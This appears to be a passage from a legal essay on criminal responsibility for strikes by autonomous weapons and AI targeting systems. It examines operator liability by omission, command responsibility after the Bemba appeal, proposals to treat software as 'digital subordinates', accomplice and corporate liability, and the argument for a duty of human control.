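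The threat of punishment might make operators more careful. Some early studies found less automation bias when people had to answer for their decisions, though other researchers dispute this. Coco also recommends designing displays that make errors easier to spot and requiring operators to explain why they approved a strike or let it go ahead. He thinks training matters most, but warns against teaching operators simply to distrust the machine. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, reportedly in part because they trusted their computer's assessment too little.

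## Criminal responsibility for failing to stop an attack

In the bus case so far, nobody knew what the weapon was about to hit. Suppose instead that the operator has a live picture from the weapon's camera and a working abort button. The weapon marks a vehicle as a tank, but he can see that it is a bus with passengers at the windows. He has time to call off the attack but does nothing, and the weapon destroys the bus.

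Most people would blame this operator far more than a commander who launched the weapon in good faith, but prosecuting him raises a technical problem. A person is normally guilty only if he had the guilty state of mind while he carried out the criminal act. This operator thought he was attacking tanks when he pressed the launch key, and he was no longer doing anything by the time he knew about the bus. A court can convict him only if it treats his inaction as a way of committing the crime, or finds that the attack he had launched was still his act when he recognised the bus.

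The Pentagon defines "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons as those that an operator can override but that can otherwise select and engage targets without further input (quoted in Heller 2023). Bo expects failures to stop such weapons to be more common than deliberate attacks on civilians, because armies will want someone to supervise an autonomous weapon in all but the most predictable surroundings.

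### When doing nothing is a crime

Commission by omission means committing a crime by failing to prevent it, despite having a legal duty to act and being able to do so. The Asser Institute (2023) gives the example of someone who could easily have saved a drowning person and chose not to, but the example leaves out the legal duty. In most countries, a stranger who walks past a drowning child is guilty of a minor offence at most, and in England the stranger has usually committed no offence. The child's father or the lifeguard may be guilty of homicide, because each had a special duty to save that child.

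Article 11 of the Swiss Criminal Code, translated in the University of Nottingham's *Omission*, lists several sources of a duty to act: the law, a contract, a dangerous undertaking that people enter into together, and the creation of a risk. An English case from 1983 illustrates the last. A man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room to go back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because, although he had started the fire by accident, he had to do something about it once he noticed it. The operator's position is similar, since he launched the weapon without meaning to harm civilians and then saw that it was about to do so.

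To convict the operator of a crime by omission, a prosecutor would have to prove four things:

- He had a legal duty to stop the attack.
- He had the capacity to stop it, which depends on time, information and a button that works.
- The passengers would have lived if he had acted.
- He had the mental element of the crime, for example because he knew that the vehicle was a civilian bus.

The causal link between an operator's inaction and the harm is unusual because inaction exerts no physical force. The philosopher Michael Moore argues that omissions cannot cause anything because they are absences, but he accepts that people can be responsible for harm that would not have happened if they had acted. Courts generally apply the same test but treat it as one of causation.

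International judges have convicted people for omissions. In 2004 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić responsible for failing to stop the use of detainees as human shields around his headquarters. But that case concerned the conduct of soldiers, and the crime was inhuman treatment, which is easier to commit by neglect than an unlawful attack.

### Bo's argument for a duty to stop the weapon

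Marta Bo applies the doctrine to autonomous weapons in *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023). The article develops two shorter pieces. One of them, her 2022 post on the law blog Opinio Juris, is the source of the example of a weapon that targets tanks and hits a bus.

She notes that both treaties punish making, directing or launching an unlawful attack, but neither expressly punishes failing to suspend one. A prosecutor therefore needs a rule that treats this failure as equivalent to launching the attack.

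Bo finds one in Article 86 of the Protocol. The article, quoted in ICRC's *Article 86*, requires states to repress grave breaches that result from "a failure to act when under a duty to do so". Wilful attacks that kill civilians are grave breaches, so the article seems to cover an operator who lets such an attack go ahead. ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* gives other examples of grave breaches by omission, such as denying a prisoner of war a fair trial or delaying his return home without good reason. People usually commit those breaches, unlike attacks, by neglecting something. But Article 86 refers to grave breaches in general, and its wording does not exclude attacks.

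The article applies only in wars between states and a few conflicts that the Protocol treats in the same way, so a prosecutor could not use it if the commander were fighting rebels. It also requires states to punish failures to act, but does not itself make any individual guilty. Most national legal systems already accept commission by omission. Where one does not, Bo says, a prosecutor could rely on Article 86 only if the country's constitution allowed it. Lawyers dispute whether customary law contains a similar rule, and SIPRI quotes Gaeta's view that customary law permits states to punish such omissions but does not oblige them to.

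Article 86 also depends on a duty established elsewhere, which Bo finds in Article 57. Under that article, an attacker must suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Humanitarian treaties mostly address states, and lawyers disagree about whether this duty binds individuals directly, though Bo sees a fair degree of consensus that it does. The duty to verify targets applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The duty to suspend does not specify who must act, but William Boothby takes it to cover the people who carry out an attack. Bo admits that monitoring a weapon may not count as carrying out an attack. The operator in the bus case also launched the weapon, so the duty applies more clearly to him than it would to a colleague who took over the console during the flight.

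Her other, more practical answer is that most states have written the duty of precaution into national law, military manuals or rules of engagement, which bind soldiers even if the treaty does not. An operator whose orders tell him to abort if he sees civilians therefore probably has a legal duty to do so. But his criminal responsibility may then depend on how well his army drafts its orders.

The words "becomes apparent" limit the duty further. An operator who recognises the bus must suspend the attack, but one who is looking at his phone has noticed nothing that would require him to do so. He has disobeyed an order to watch the screen, and somebody may have breached the duty to verify the target, but that duty falls on those who plan or decide on the attack. An attentive operator can therefore face greater legal risk than an inattentive one, unless a court treats the duty to supervise as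 including a duty to look.

Bo then uses the idea of a "guarantor" to explain why the operator's duty is strong enough to make him responsible for the deaths. In national criminal law, a guarantor is someone who must protect a particular person or control a particular danger. Bo relies on the legal scholar Michael Duttwiler, who includes dangers from things as well as people. The owner of a fierce dog must keep it away from children, and Bo thinks someone who supervises an autonomous weapon has a comparable duty towards the people it might attack. This avoids the difficulty with superior responsibility, which requires a human subordinate who commits a crime, because a guarantor can be responsible for a dog or a machine that is incapable of guilt.

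This part of the argument is convincing because an army puts an operator at the console largely to guard against the weapon choosing the wrong target, and he accepts that task. The Swiss rule on creating a risk would apply to the operator too, and it might apply to the commander if someone tells him about the bus in time to stop the attack.

### Why the argument is weaker at the ICC

The Rome Statute punishes commanders who fail to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but it contains no general rule that treats an omission like an act. According to SIPRI, such a rule failed during the negotiations because delegates could not agree on its requirements. This could mean that states rejected the idea, or only that they could not agree on how to phrase it. Kai Ambos favors the second reading in *Omission, in Particular Command Responsibility*. He thinks a general principle of law makes people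 liable for omissions, though only under strict conditions.

Ambos has some support in Article 21 of the Statute, which lets judges turn to general principles of law when the treaty gives no answer. Coco also thinks that a user may be a perpetrator by omission if he realises that an AI system is acting unlawfully, has a duty to stop it and chooses not to. But judges must interpret the Statute's crimes strictly, and a defence lawyer would argue that they should not supply a rule the drafters considered and left out.

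The Statute's definition of the crime causes another difficulty, because Bo notes that commission by omission seems to apply only to crimes of result. A lifeguard can fail to prevent a death, but it is less clear how anyone can "direct" an attack by doing nothing. Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, observes in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects and Criminal Accountability* that the law almost always defines war crimes of attack by conduct and not by result. That helps a prosecutor in a case against the commander but hinders one against the operator, because the definition includes no result that he could have failed to prevent. The Protocol's version of the crime suits a case of omission much better.

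Bo reports an objection from Knut Dörmann, who wrote a standard commentary on the Statute's war crimes. Dörmann holds that failing to take precautions, including failing to suspend an attack, is a war crime only if it shows an intent to attack civilians. A commander who never checks his targets may be careless, or he may not mind hitting civilians, and the missing checks are evidence that helps a court decide which.

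The operator who recognised the bus risks conviction even under Dörmann's approach. He saw a clear picture of civilians and did not press the button that would have saved them, which is very strong evidence of intent. But it proves his intent at that moment, not when he launched the weapon, so the prosecutor would still need an act at the later moment or a rule on omissions. Dörmann's view makes a much greater difference for an operator who was distracted or unsure, because his inaction shows no intent.

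A prosecutor at the ICC might do better to argue that the attack was a continuing act than to rely on the doctrine of omission. In an English case from 1968, a driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, possibly by accident, and then refused to move it. The judges agreed that an omission would not have been enough for assault, but convicted him because driving onto the foot and staying there was one continuing act, which became criminal when he decided to stay. A court could take the same view of an attack with an autonomous weapon. The ICRC already holds that the attack begins when the user activates the weapon, and Gaeta regards the attack as the user's act. If that act continues until impact, the operator was still attacking when he learned about the bus. The argument would not work if nobody could recall the weapon, since the user's part would have ended at launch, or if the accused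 was a colleague who took over the console after the launch.

Some supervisory systems make silence even easier to classify as conduct. Suppose an officer tells a gun crew to open fire in one minute unless he says otherwise, then sees a school bus drive into the target area and says nothing. Anyone would regard his silence as an act, because he and the crew had agreed that it meant "fire". A weapon that shows its target and attacks unless the operator vetoes it works in much the same way. If the operator knows that the weapon will attack without a veto and lets the time run out, a court could reasonably find that he directed the attack. The argument is weaker if the weapon only sends back pictures and isn't designed to wait for a response.

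### Three seconds or three minutes

Bo writes that most national legal systems and the case law of the Yugoslavia tribunal hold people liable for an omission only if they were able to act. She quotes the lawyers Marco Sassòli and Anne Quintin, who argue that formal authority matters less than who has "the practical possibility to take precautions" and the necessary knowledge of the risks. This reasoning also counts against an operator who had a working button to stop the strike but was not allowed to use it without asking. The need for permission would be a poor excuse for failing to save a bus full of civilians.

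Whether an operator could have stopped the weapon depends on details that an engineer would have to explain in court. Suppose he needs two seconds to recognise the bus and one second to press the button, and the signal and the weapon's turn away from the target take another second and a half. If the weapon shows him its target three seconds before impact, he would need four and a half seconds to stop the attack and has only three. So he is not guilty by omission, even if he was indifferent or glad to see it happen.

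An operator with three minutes has enough time to look twice, call the commander and still stop the attack. If he recognises the bus and lets the three minutes pass, he has the capacity that the doctrine requires. But three minutes may help him very little if he is supervising sixty weapons and all of them find a target at once, because he then has three seconds for each. He may also have been waiting for an hour, since the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance exactly when or where it will strike (ICRC, 2026).

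An operator needs information as well as time to stop an attack. If the console shows a map with a red square and the word "tank", he could watch it for three minutes and still have no reason to intervene. SIPRI asks whether the duty to verify a target requires a user in such cases to know the actual target, only its type, or the objects and features likely to trigger the weapon during the attack. A user who knows only the type, as the commander did, cannot correct a mistake about a particular vehicle. The operator also needs a connection to the weapon. If an enemy jams the signal, the operator cannot stop the attack, however much information and time he has.

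The table below shows the rough outcome of each variation in an international war in which the Protocol applies. It assumes that the operator had a duty to stop an unlawful attack and that the court accepts recklessness, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did.

| What happened at the console | Could he have stopped it? | State of mind | Criminal responsibility by omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three seconds, clear picture, he sees the bus | No | Knowledge | No |
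| Three minutes, clear picture, he sees the bus | Yes | Knowledge | Yes |
| Three minutes, blurred picture, he suspects a bus and lets the attack run | Yes | Recklessness, if the risk was unjustified | Probably |
| Three minutes, clear picture, he trusts the word "tank" and never looks | Yes | Negligence at most | No |
| Three minutes, clear picture, the enemy jams the link | No | Knowledge | No |

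Bo's 2023 article therefore treats the ability to supervise the weapon, intervene and stop it as a precondition for criminal responsibility in at least some of the situations she expects. Control is a condition of liability for failing to stop an attack, but a commander who knowingly launches the weapon at civilians is guilty even if he cannot recall it. Someone whose only alleged fault is failing to stop an attack is not liable if he had no means of stopping it.

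Heller, who favours the use of autonomous weapons, stresses the biases and emotions that limit human judgment in targeting. Those limits affect a supervisor as much as a gunner, so a court should be slow to assume that an operator could have stopped an attack just because the weapon had an abort button. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado could nominally have held fire, but they did not know they needed to.

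### Is an omission easier to prove?

Bo also thinks the doctrine partly closes the responsibility gap. She argues that it is hard to prove a person caused and foresaw harm when a machine stands between their act and the harm, and that proving both is "less cumbersome" in a case of omission. She cites the American scholar George Fletcher for the idea that this kind of liability offers substitutes for the usual proof of causation and fault.

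She has a point about causation. A prosecutor who charges the commander over the launch may have to explain why the software mistook a bus for a tank, and SIPRI warns that a causal link can be hard to establish because it is unclear how such systems work. If the prosecutor charges the operator instead, he does not have to explain the software's mistake. He needs to show when the bus appeared on the screen, when the weapon struck and how long an abort would have taken, and the weapon's records may contain all three.

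But the doctrine replaces one technical question about the machine with another, because the prosecutor also has to prove that the weapon would have obeyed an abort command. German courts require a probability bordering on certainty that the omitted act would have prevented the harm. If the command gets through only nine times out of ten in tests, the defence can argue that there was a one in ten chance that the passengers would have died anyway, which may well be enough for an acquittal. This is even harder to prove with a swarm, because another drone might have taken over the target as soon as the operator called off the first one.

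Her claim is weaker on fault. The Protocol requires that the operator acted wilfully, and breaching a duty to supervise does not show that he knew about the bus. The doctrine instead changes the moment at which a court examines his state of mind. At launch he knew only that some vehicle might come along the road, whereas three minutes before impact he had a particular bus in front of him. If the picture was clear and he was looking at it, he would have trouble denying what he knew. This gives the prosecutor better evidence without changing the standard of fault.

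Bo expects most failures to stop a weapon to be reckless or negligent. The doctrine helps much less in those cases because it does not resolve the dispute over recklessness. Bo acknowledges this in her 2022 post and describes three gaps in the law: courts may not accept an omission as a way of committing the crime, there is no separate war crime of indiscriminate attack, and the status of conscious risk-taking is uncertain. All three could affect the case against an operator who sees tanks and buses mixed together on the road, realises that the weapon may not tell them apart and lets it carry on.

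The condition of capacity also gives armies a bad incentive. If an operator is liable only when he could have stopped the weapon, the army can protect him by removing the abort button or by giving him so many weapons to watch that he can never react in time. In many legal systems, a person who deliberately makes himself unable to do his duty cannot use that inability as a defence, so an operator who unplugs the console to avoid seeing what the weapon hits would not escape liability. But this rule does not cover an operator whose console has no abort button because a procurement office left it out years earlier to save money. The prosecutor must then base the case on the launch and what the commander knew at that time. Bo wants a treaty obligation to ensure human control partly for this reason, since omission liability can reach only operators who have been given the means to intervene.

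## Responsibility of commanders and accomplices

If the operator in the bus case had no abort button, a prosecutor may look for a defendant who was less directly involved, such as the general above the commander, the official who bought the weapon or the firm that maintained its software. International criminal law has rules for people who order crimes, help with them or let others commit them. Courts have used these rules to convict politicians, generals and businessmen who never fired a shot. But nearly all these rules apply only if somebody else committed a crime, and perhaps nobody did in the bus case.

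### What makes a superior responsible

Article 28 of the Rome Statute deals with superiors. A military commander is responsible for a crime by his forces if the prosecutor can prove four things:

- Someone under his command committed a crime that the court can try.
- He had effective control over that person, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish the crime.
- He knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known.
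- He failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent or repress it, or to report it to authorities who could investigate.

The words "should have known" are unusual in the Rome Statute, which otherwise requires intent and knowledge. They allow a court to hold a commander responsible for an intentional attack on civilians even if he was only negligent in failing to find out about it. The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda held commanders responsible only if they had some information that put them on notice. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) explains that the ICC's wording requires commanders to seek out such information. The Statute is more lenient towards civilian superiors, such as the head of an intelligence agency, who are responsible only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that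 clearly indicated them.

Article 28 also requires that the crimes result from the superior's failure to exercise control properly. Some judges have asked whether the crime would have happened if the superior had done his duty, while others see no need for a causal link. The requirement makes little sense when the superior's only fault is failing to punish a crime that was already over, since he cannot have caused it.

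### The Bemba appeal

The case of Jean-Pierre Bemba shows how hard these conditions are to meet. In October 2002 he sent part of his militia from Congo into the Central African Republic to help its president fight a rebellion. Over the following months his men murdered, raped and looted. Bemba mostly stayed in Congo. In 2016 the ICC's trial judges convicted him as the militia's commander and sentenced him to eighteen years in prison. In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

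The trial judges had listed ten signs of effective control, including the power to issue orders and make troops obey them, to discipline and replace people, to send forces into combat and withdraw them, and to control weapons and money. The conviction was overturned on a different point, the measures Bemba took to stop the crimes. He had set up inquiries, warned his troops in a speech and had a few soldiers tried for looting. The trial judges thought this far too little and suspected that he mainly wanted to protect his militia's reputation.

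The majority on appeal held that the trial judges had judged him unfairly. He was a remote commander with troops in a foreign country, which made investigations harder, and a commander need not take every measure that a court can think of afterwards. As Buchan and Tsagourias summarise the judgment, flaws in a commander's measures count against him only if they were serious and he knew of them, was able to correct them and had the authority to do so. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

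This matters for AI because many officers who oversee drones and targeting software also work far from the fighting. A general might learn that his operators accept the software's proposals without looking at them, and respond by ordering a training course and asking for monthly reports. If the course changes little, he still has a fairly good defence after Bemba, unless he knew this and could have done more.

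### The case for treating a weapon as a subordinate

The bus case raises a different difficulty, because no soldier under the general meant to attack civilians. Some lawyers therefore propose treating the weapon itself as the subordinate. A prosecutor would then not have to prove that the general intended to hit a bus, only that he should have known the weapon might attack one.

Buchan and Tsagourias develop this argument for autonomous cyber weapons, which are programs that find and attack computer networks by themselves. Their example is Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked centrifuges at the Iranian enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant had no internet connection, so once the worm was inside, it could not communicate with the people who had sent it. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander's relationship with such a weapon resembles his relationship with his soldiers. He gives it a task,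 limits its targets and how long it operates, watches what it does and can withdraw it. He controls soldiers through personal and institutional means and the weapon through technical ones, but both operate within the same system of command.

Before an attack, the commander would have to make sure that the weapon had passed its tests and that he understood its limits. If he did not install an available update that distinguished civilian networks from military ones more accurately, he should have known that the old version was more likely to err. After an unlawful attack, he would have to get the defect repaired or take the weapon out of service.

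The remaining requirement is that the subordinate committed a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest two ways a weapon could meet it. The first is that a weapon can have the mental element, because it senses its surroundings and its code determines what its attack will do. The second, which they prefer, is that the outward part of the crime is enough. If a mentally ill soldier kills civilians, a court may find him not guilty because of his illness, but the commander who let him do it must still answer for it. They argue that a commander should likewise answer for a weapon that attacks civilians, although nobody can blame the weapon.

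### Spadaro's answer

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects both the comparison of autonomous weapons to soldiers and the idea that a machine can commit the underlying crime. Commanders decide where to send all their weapons, when to withdraw them and what to aim them at, but this does not make a howitzer a subordinate. Several of the signs of control from the Bemba trial, such as promotion and discipline, make sense only for people. Military training also assumes that soldiers have common sense, basic morality and a fear of punishment, none of which a commander can rely on in a machine.

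Spadaro concludes that a commander lacks effective control over a weapon because the commander cannot punish it or hand it over to a prosecutor. This argument is less decisive than it seems, because a commander also cannot punish a soldier who dies while massacring civilians, but may still be responsible for failing to prevent the massacre.

She is more convincing on the underlying crime. An excuse such as mental illness applies to a person in exceptional circumstances, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. The ill soldier is also a poorer comparison for the bus case than a healthy soldier who honestly mistakes the bus for a tank and fires. The healthy soldier has committed no war crime, and his commander is not responsible under Article 28. If only the outward act counted when a weapon makes the same mistake, the commander would be criminally responsible for errors by machines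 but not for identical errors by people, and it is hard to see why the law should make that distinction.

Whether commanders can be held responsible for what AI systems do also depends heavily on the nature of superior responsibility, which is disputed. Buchan and Tsagourias see it as responsibility for the commander's own neglect of duty, as judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal did in the Halilović case. On that view the subordinate's guilt matters less. But they acknowledge that Article 28 makes a commander responsible "for" the crimes of his forces. Coco thinks that a separate offence of neglect could cover AI systems too, though this would take considerable legal development.

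The proposal also has a practical weakness. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander may lack effective control over a weapon that decides too fast for him to follow or works inside a network he cannot reach, and that he has no such control over a weapon that pursues its own goals outside his command. Their theory therefore works best for weapons that a commander can supervise and stop, which are also the weapons for which a prosecutor can most easily show what he knew and failed to do.

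### "Digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators"

Scharf and Bazzy go further than the argument about cyber weapons and propose that courts treat decision-support systems such as Lavender and the Gospel as "digital subordinates". They suggest that judges could adapt the existing rules rather than wait for a new treaty, because they expect states to resist one and fear that reopening the Geneva Conventions would weaken them.

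A commander must train his subordinates, intervene when they are about to break the law and discipline them afterwards. According to Scharf and Bazzy, training a digital subordinate means designing it to respect the rules on attacks, testing it and correcting its errors. Intervening means watching it in operation and stopping it if necessary. They would discipline the people responsible for the system, because the software is not sentient and does not decide autonomously.

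Scharf and Bazzy would count programmers, procurement officials and operators as commanders of an AI system, each at their own layer. They reason that someone who chooses the training data, or sets the score above which the software marks a person as a militant, may influence who dies more than the officer who later approves the strike.

The person who set the threshold has more influence over the outcome than an analyst with twenty seconds per target, but Article 28 requires effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias, who are otherwise sympathetic to extending the doctrine, point out that courts have consistently refused to equate even strong influence with effective control. They would treat a programmer as a commander only in very exceptional circumstances, and they exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorise a weapon. The statement that the software does not decide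 autonomously also undermines the proposal, because it means there is no subordinate who could have committed the crime.

Under the second half of the proposal, "digital co-perpetrators", a person who knowingly uses an AI system despite known or foreseeable risks would be an accessory to the war crimes that result. The system itself would count as an uncharged perpetrator. Scharf and Bazzy say this would remove the incentive for developers and officers to stay ignorant of how their systems work. They cite as precedent the ICC's conviction of Katanga as an accessory to the attack on Bogoro. They read it as a case about conscious participation in a violent system with foreseeable outcomes, in which the judges gave more weight to contribution and causation than to mental state.

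The judgment does not support that reading well. Katanga supplied weapons to fighters who shared a criminal purpose, and he knew what they intended to do. The judges found that rapes took place during and after the attack, but acquitted him of these because they were not part of the group's common purpose. If taking part in a system with foreseeable results had been enough, they might well have convicted him of the rapes too. A court would have even more trouble with Lavender, because software has no criminal intention for a developer to know about.

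### The bus case and the rule of strict construction

Both proposals must also comply with Article 22 of the Statute, which requires judges to construe crimes strictly. A prosecutor might answer that this rule covers only the definitions of crimes, not the provisions on who is responsible for them. Even then, Article 28 applies to crimes committed by "forces", which a leading commentary cited by Spadaro reads as organised armed forces, groups and units. No ordinary reading of the word includes a targeting program. Scharf and Bazzy themselves describe AI systems as "analogous to subordinates", and Article 22 bars judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy.

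In *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, Kgomosotho (2025) warns more broadly against changing what "commander" and "command responsibility" mean in international criminal law. The policy note compares such changes to the vocabulary that states invented to justify drone strikes after 2001. It argues that because international law changes through the consent of states, new terms for existing duties need as much scrutiny as "meaningful human control" received. The warning applies here even though those proposing the new terms want more accountability, because a defendant is entitled to be judged under the law that states agreed to.

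Suppose a court nevertheless applied the idea to the autonomous weapon in the bus case. The weapon would be the subordinate and its attack on the bus the crime. If test reports had mentioned confusion between buses and tanks and the commander had not read them, he should have known. The court would then convict him in connection with an intentional attack on civilians, although nobody intended one. If a decision-support system had marked the bus and an officer had approved the strike in good faith, the same reasoning could also implicate the programmer and the procurement official. Some of these people may have been careless, but calling them war criminals would misdescribe what they did, because none of them meant to attack civilians. Spadaro similarly objects that the change would conflict with the principle of no punishment without guilt.

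### Operators who approve targets unread

The doctrine applies without adaptation when the subordinates are people. For example, a targeting team in a headquarters might use software that proposes vehicles to strike. The operators must open a picture of each vehicle before approving a strike, but they stop doing so to meet a quota. Over two weeks, the strikes they approve hit several buses. They learn this from a report and carry on as before. Their colonel reads the report and the software's log, which shows an approval every two seconds with no picture opened, and does nothing.

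If recklessness is enough for guilt, as it was at the Yugoslavia tribunal, the operators will probably commit a war crime the next time they hit a bus, because they know of the risk and could avoid it by opening the picture. The colonel knows what they are doing and could discipline them, lower the quota or lock the software until someone opens the picture. He is therefore responsible as their superior, even though a program drew up the list.

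The case is harder to prove at the ICC because the operators must have been virtually certain that they were approving an attack on civilians, as they would be if someone had told them that most vehicles on that morning's list were buses. The prosecutor must prove this knowledge for the operators but only negligence for the colonel. If the operators trust the software and suspect nothing, they commit no crime, so the colonel is not responsible as a superior, however badly he ran the team. He could then be convicted only if he had the necessary intent himself.

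Spadaro thinks the doctrine is also a useful guide to what superiors must do. They should have their operators trained in how a system works, how it can fail and how to switch it off. They should limit where and for how long operators use it, and collect reports on what it has struck. The first malfunction may not involve a crime by anyone, but it puts superiors and operators on notice, and superiors may then have to withdraw the system until programmers have corrected it.

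But even a superior who has notice is responsible under Article 28 only if a subordinate commits a crime. If the second strike on a bus is again an honest mistake, the superior is not responsible. He may have breached the duty of precaution, but that breach is not a crime.

Software could make it easier to prove what a commander knew. In Bemba's trial, the judges had to use witnesses and radio logs to work out which reports had reached him. A targeting program can record who saw a warning, when, and for how long. A commander with access to such a log will find it hard to argue that he could not have known.

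### Ordering and common plans

A superior who orders a crime is responsible under Article 25 of the Statute if someone then commits or attempts it. The commander in the bus case ordered an attack on tanks, which is lawful. If he had set the weapon to strike buses, he would have committed the crime himself rather than ordered it. If he had known that the vehicle was a bus but told the operator it was a tank, he would still be responsible, because the Statute also covers people who commit a crime through another person, whether or not that person is guilty.

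Orders about procedure are harder to judge. A commander who tells his staff to approve eighty targets an hour without opening the pictures has not told them to attack civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges thought it enough that a person giving an order knows there is a substantial likelihood that someone will commit a crime in carrying it out. That standard could cover the commander if the error rate is high. The ICC requires near-certainty, which would again protect him in most cases.

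People can also commit a crime together, as in Coco's example of the analyst, the engineer and the general who misuse a targeting system. If the engineer overrides the safeguards only because the general told him that they slow the system down, he still makes an essential contribution, but he is not a co-perpetrator because he does not know that the plan will lead to a crime.

Prosecutors have long had trouble sorting out contributions of this kind. *The Combatant's Stance* (Ohlin, 2016) describes a trial over the killing of an American bomber crew whom German forces captured on the island of Borkum in 1944. Soldiers and civilians beat the airmen on a march through the streets, and someone eventually shot them. Because the prosecutor could not tell whose blow had done what, he called the accused "cogs in the wheel of common design". The Yugoslavia tribunal later cited the case when it developed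 the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise. The extended form of this doctrine also holds members of a group with a criminal plan responsible for crimes outside the plan that were a natural and foreseeable consequence of it.

Some scholars want to apply the extended form of joint criminal enterprise to AI, since an unplanned strike by a weapon might count as a foreseeable consequence. Coco is unpersuaded. The doctrine requires a criminal plan, and developers may do their work years before anyone uses the system. The unplanned act must also be a crime, which it is not if only a machine carried it out. In the bus case, the plan was to stop an armoured column, which was not criminal. The Rome Statute does not include the doctrine, and Scharf and Bazzy add that the war crimes court in Cambodia refused to apply the extended form. They criticise it for diluting the mental element, although their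 own idea of digital co-perpetrators would do much the same.

### Developers, intelligence officers and suppliers

Coco uses two further scenarios to show what accomplices must do and know. In one, a software engineer at a state intelligence agency writes a social media algorithm that promotes posts inciting violence against an ethnic minority. He knows this will worsen the persecution, and mobs go on to attack the group. This is instigation, which means prompting others to commit a crime.

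The engineer need not have met the attackers or know who they are, but his algorithm must have substantially influenced their decision. If they had decided to attack before they saw the posts, he is not guilty of instigation. A prosecutor would therefore need evidence of what the attackers read and when, as well as internal messages and design choices that show what the engineer wanted the algorithm to do.

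In the other scenario, an intelligence officer oversees a surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. He knows that it is biased and could be misused but justifies it on national security grounds. The government then uses the data to round up and detain members of the targeted group, which may amount to the crime against humanity of persecution. The officer has helped the government do this, but he did not necessarily want it to happen.

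Whether the officer is guilty as an accomplice depends on which court tries him. The older tribunals convicted people whose help had a substantial effect on a crime if they knew that they were assisting it. The Rome Statute, which governs the ICC, requires that the accomplice acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Coco thinks the officer could be liable under the older rule but might not be under the ICC's. Even under the older rule, a court would have to decide whether being aware that a government might misuse a system counts as knowing that it will. A memo about planned arrests would be stronger evidence of that knowledge than a general warning about bias.

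Suppliers may fall under another part of Article 25, which covers people who contribute to a crime committed by a group with a common purpose. The supplier must contribute intentionally, and must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. In Coco's example, a technology firm's client plans to use an AI system for crimes. Someone who knowingly provides or maintains the system for that client could be liable. A supplier who sold the same system a year earlier to a government with no such plans would not be liable.

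The main differences are these.

| Form of participation | What the accused does | What he must have in mind | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Uses his authority to make someone commit a crime | Near-certainty at the ICC; awareness of a substantial likelihood at the Yugoslavia tribunal | A commander tells an operator to strike a vehicle that both know is a bus |
| Co-perpetration | Makes an essential contribution to a common plan | Intent, and awareness that the plan will lead to a crime | The general, the analyst and the engineer |
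| Instigation | Prompts others to commit a crime | Awareness that his conduct will influence them | The engineer who promotes hateful posts |
| Aiding | Gives help, with a substantial effect on the crime at the older tribunals | Purpose at the ICC; knowledge at the older tribunals | The intelligence officer |
| Contributing to a group crime | Intentionally helps a group with a common purpose | The aim of furthering its criminal activity, or knowledge of its intention | The supplier who maintains the system |

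None of these forms of participation applies to the people behind the strike on the bus. The engineers who wrote the recognition software cannot have assisted a war crime if nobody committed one, even though they helped to bring about the strike and an accomplice can act long before a crime and far away from it. The commander would himself be guilty if, for example, he had sent the weapon to a bus station knowing that it would attack buses. An engineer who learned of that plan and loosened the target profile to suit it could then be an accomplice.

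### Companies

The ICC tries only people, so it cannot try the firm that made the weapon. During the negotiations in Rome, France proposed giving the court jurisdiction over companies, but states did not agree. Spadaro notes that in the United States, by contrast, a company can be guilty of crimes its agents commit on its behalf, for its benefit and within their authority.

The people who run a company have no such immunity. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from the firm that had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. It convicted the owner and his deputy, who knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. It acquitted a technician because there was no evidence that he could have influenced the deliveries.

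In an arms company today, such knowledge may be split between employees. For example, an engineer might know that the weapon confuses buses with tanks, while a sales manager knows that the army will use it on a road with a bus service. Neither knows enough to be an accomplice. Only the company has both facts in its files, and the ICC cannot try companies.

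## Does the law of war crimes imply a duty of human control?

If the commander in the bus case did not know what his weapon would hit and the operator could not stop it, a prosecutor has no good case against either of them, and so none against anyone as their accomplice. Many campaigners and some lawyers infer that states must keep such weapons under human control, because otherwise war crimes would go unpunished. Their argument has four steps:

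1. States must ensure that courts can punish war crimes.
2. A court can punish a war crime only if somebody acted, or failed to act, with the fault and the capacity that the crime requires.
3. For some uses of AI, nobody meets these conditions unless someone has control over the weapon.
4. So states must keep such uses of AI under human control.

Few lawyers would dispute the second step. Swart might, since her strict liability for machines does not require fault, but even she accepts that the ICC has ruled out strict liability for people. The other steps are all open to serious objections.

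### What the duty to prosecute covers

The 1949 Geneva Conventions oblige states to pass laws with "effective penal sanctions" for grave breaches, search for alleged offenders, and try them or hand them over to another state for trial. Docherty (2016) relied on the obligation to prosecute in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an address to diplomats in Geneva for the campaign group Human Rights Watch. She said that weapons with no human in the loop "threaten to undermine that foundational norm" of individual responsibility. Human Rights Watch has also argued from the right to a remedy in human rights law, which it says obliges states to prosecute serious violations of humanitarian law and provide reparations.

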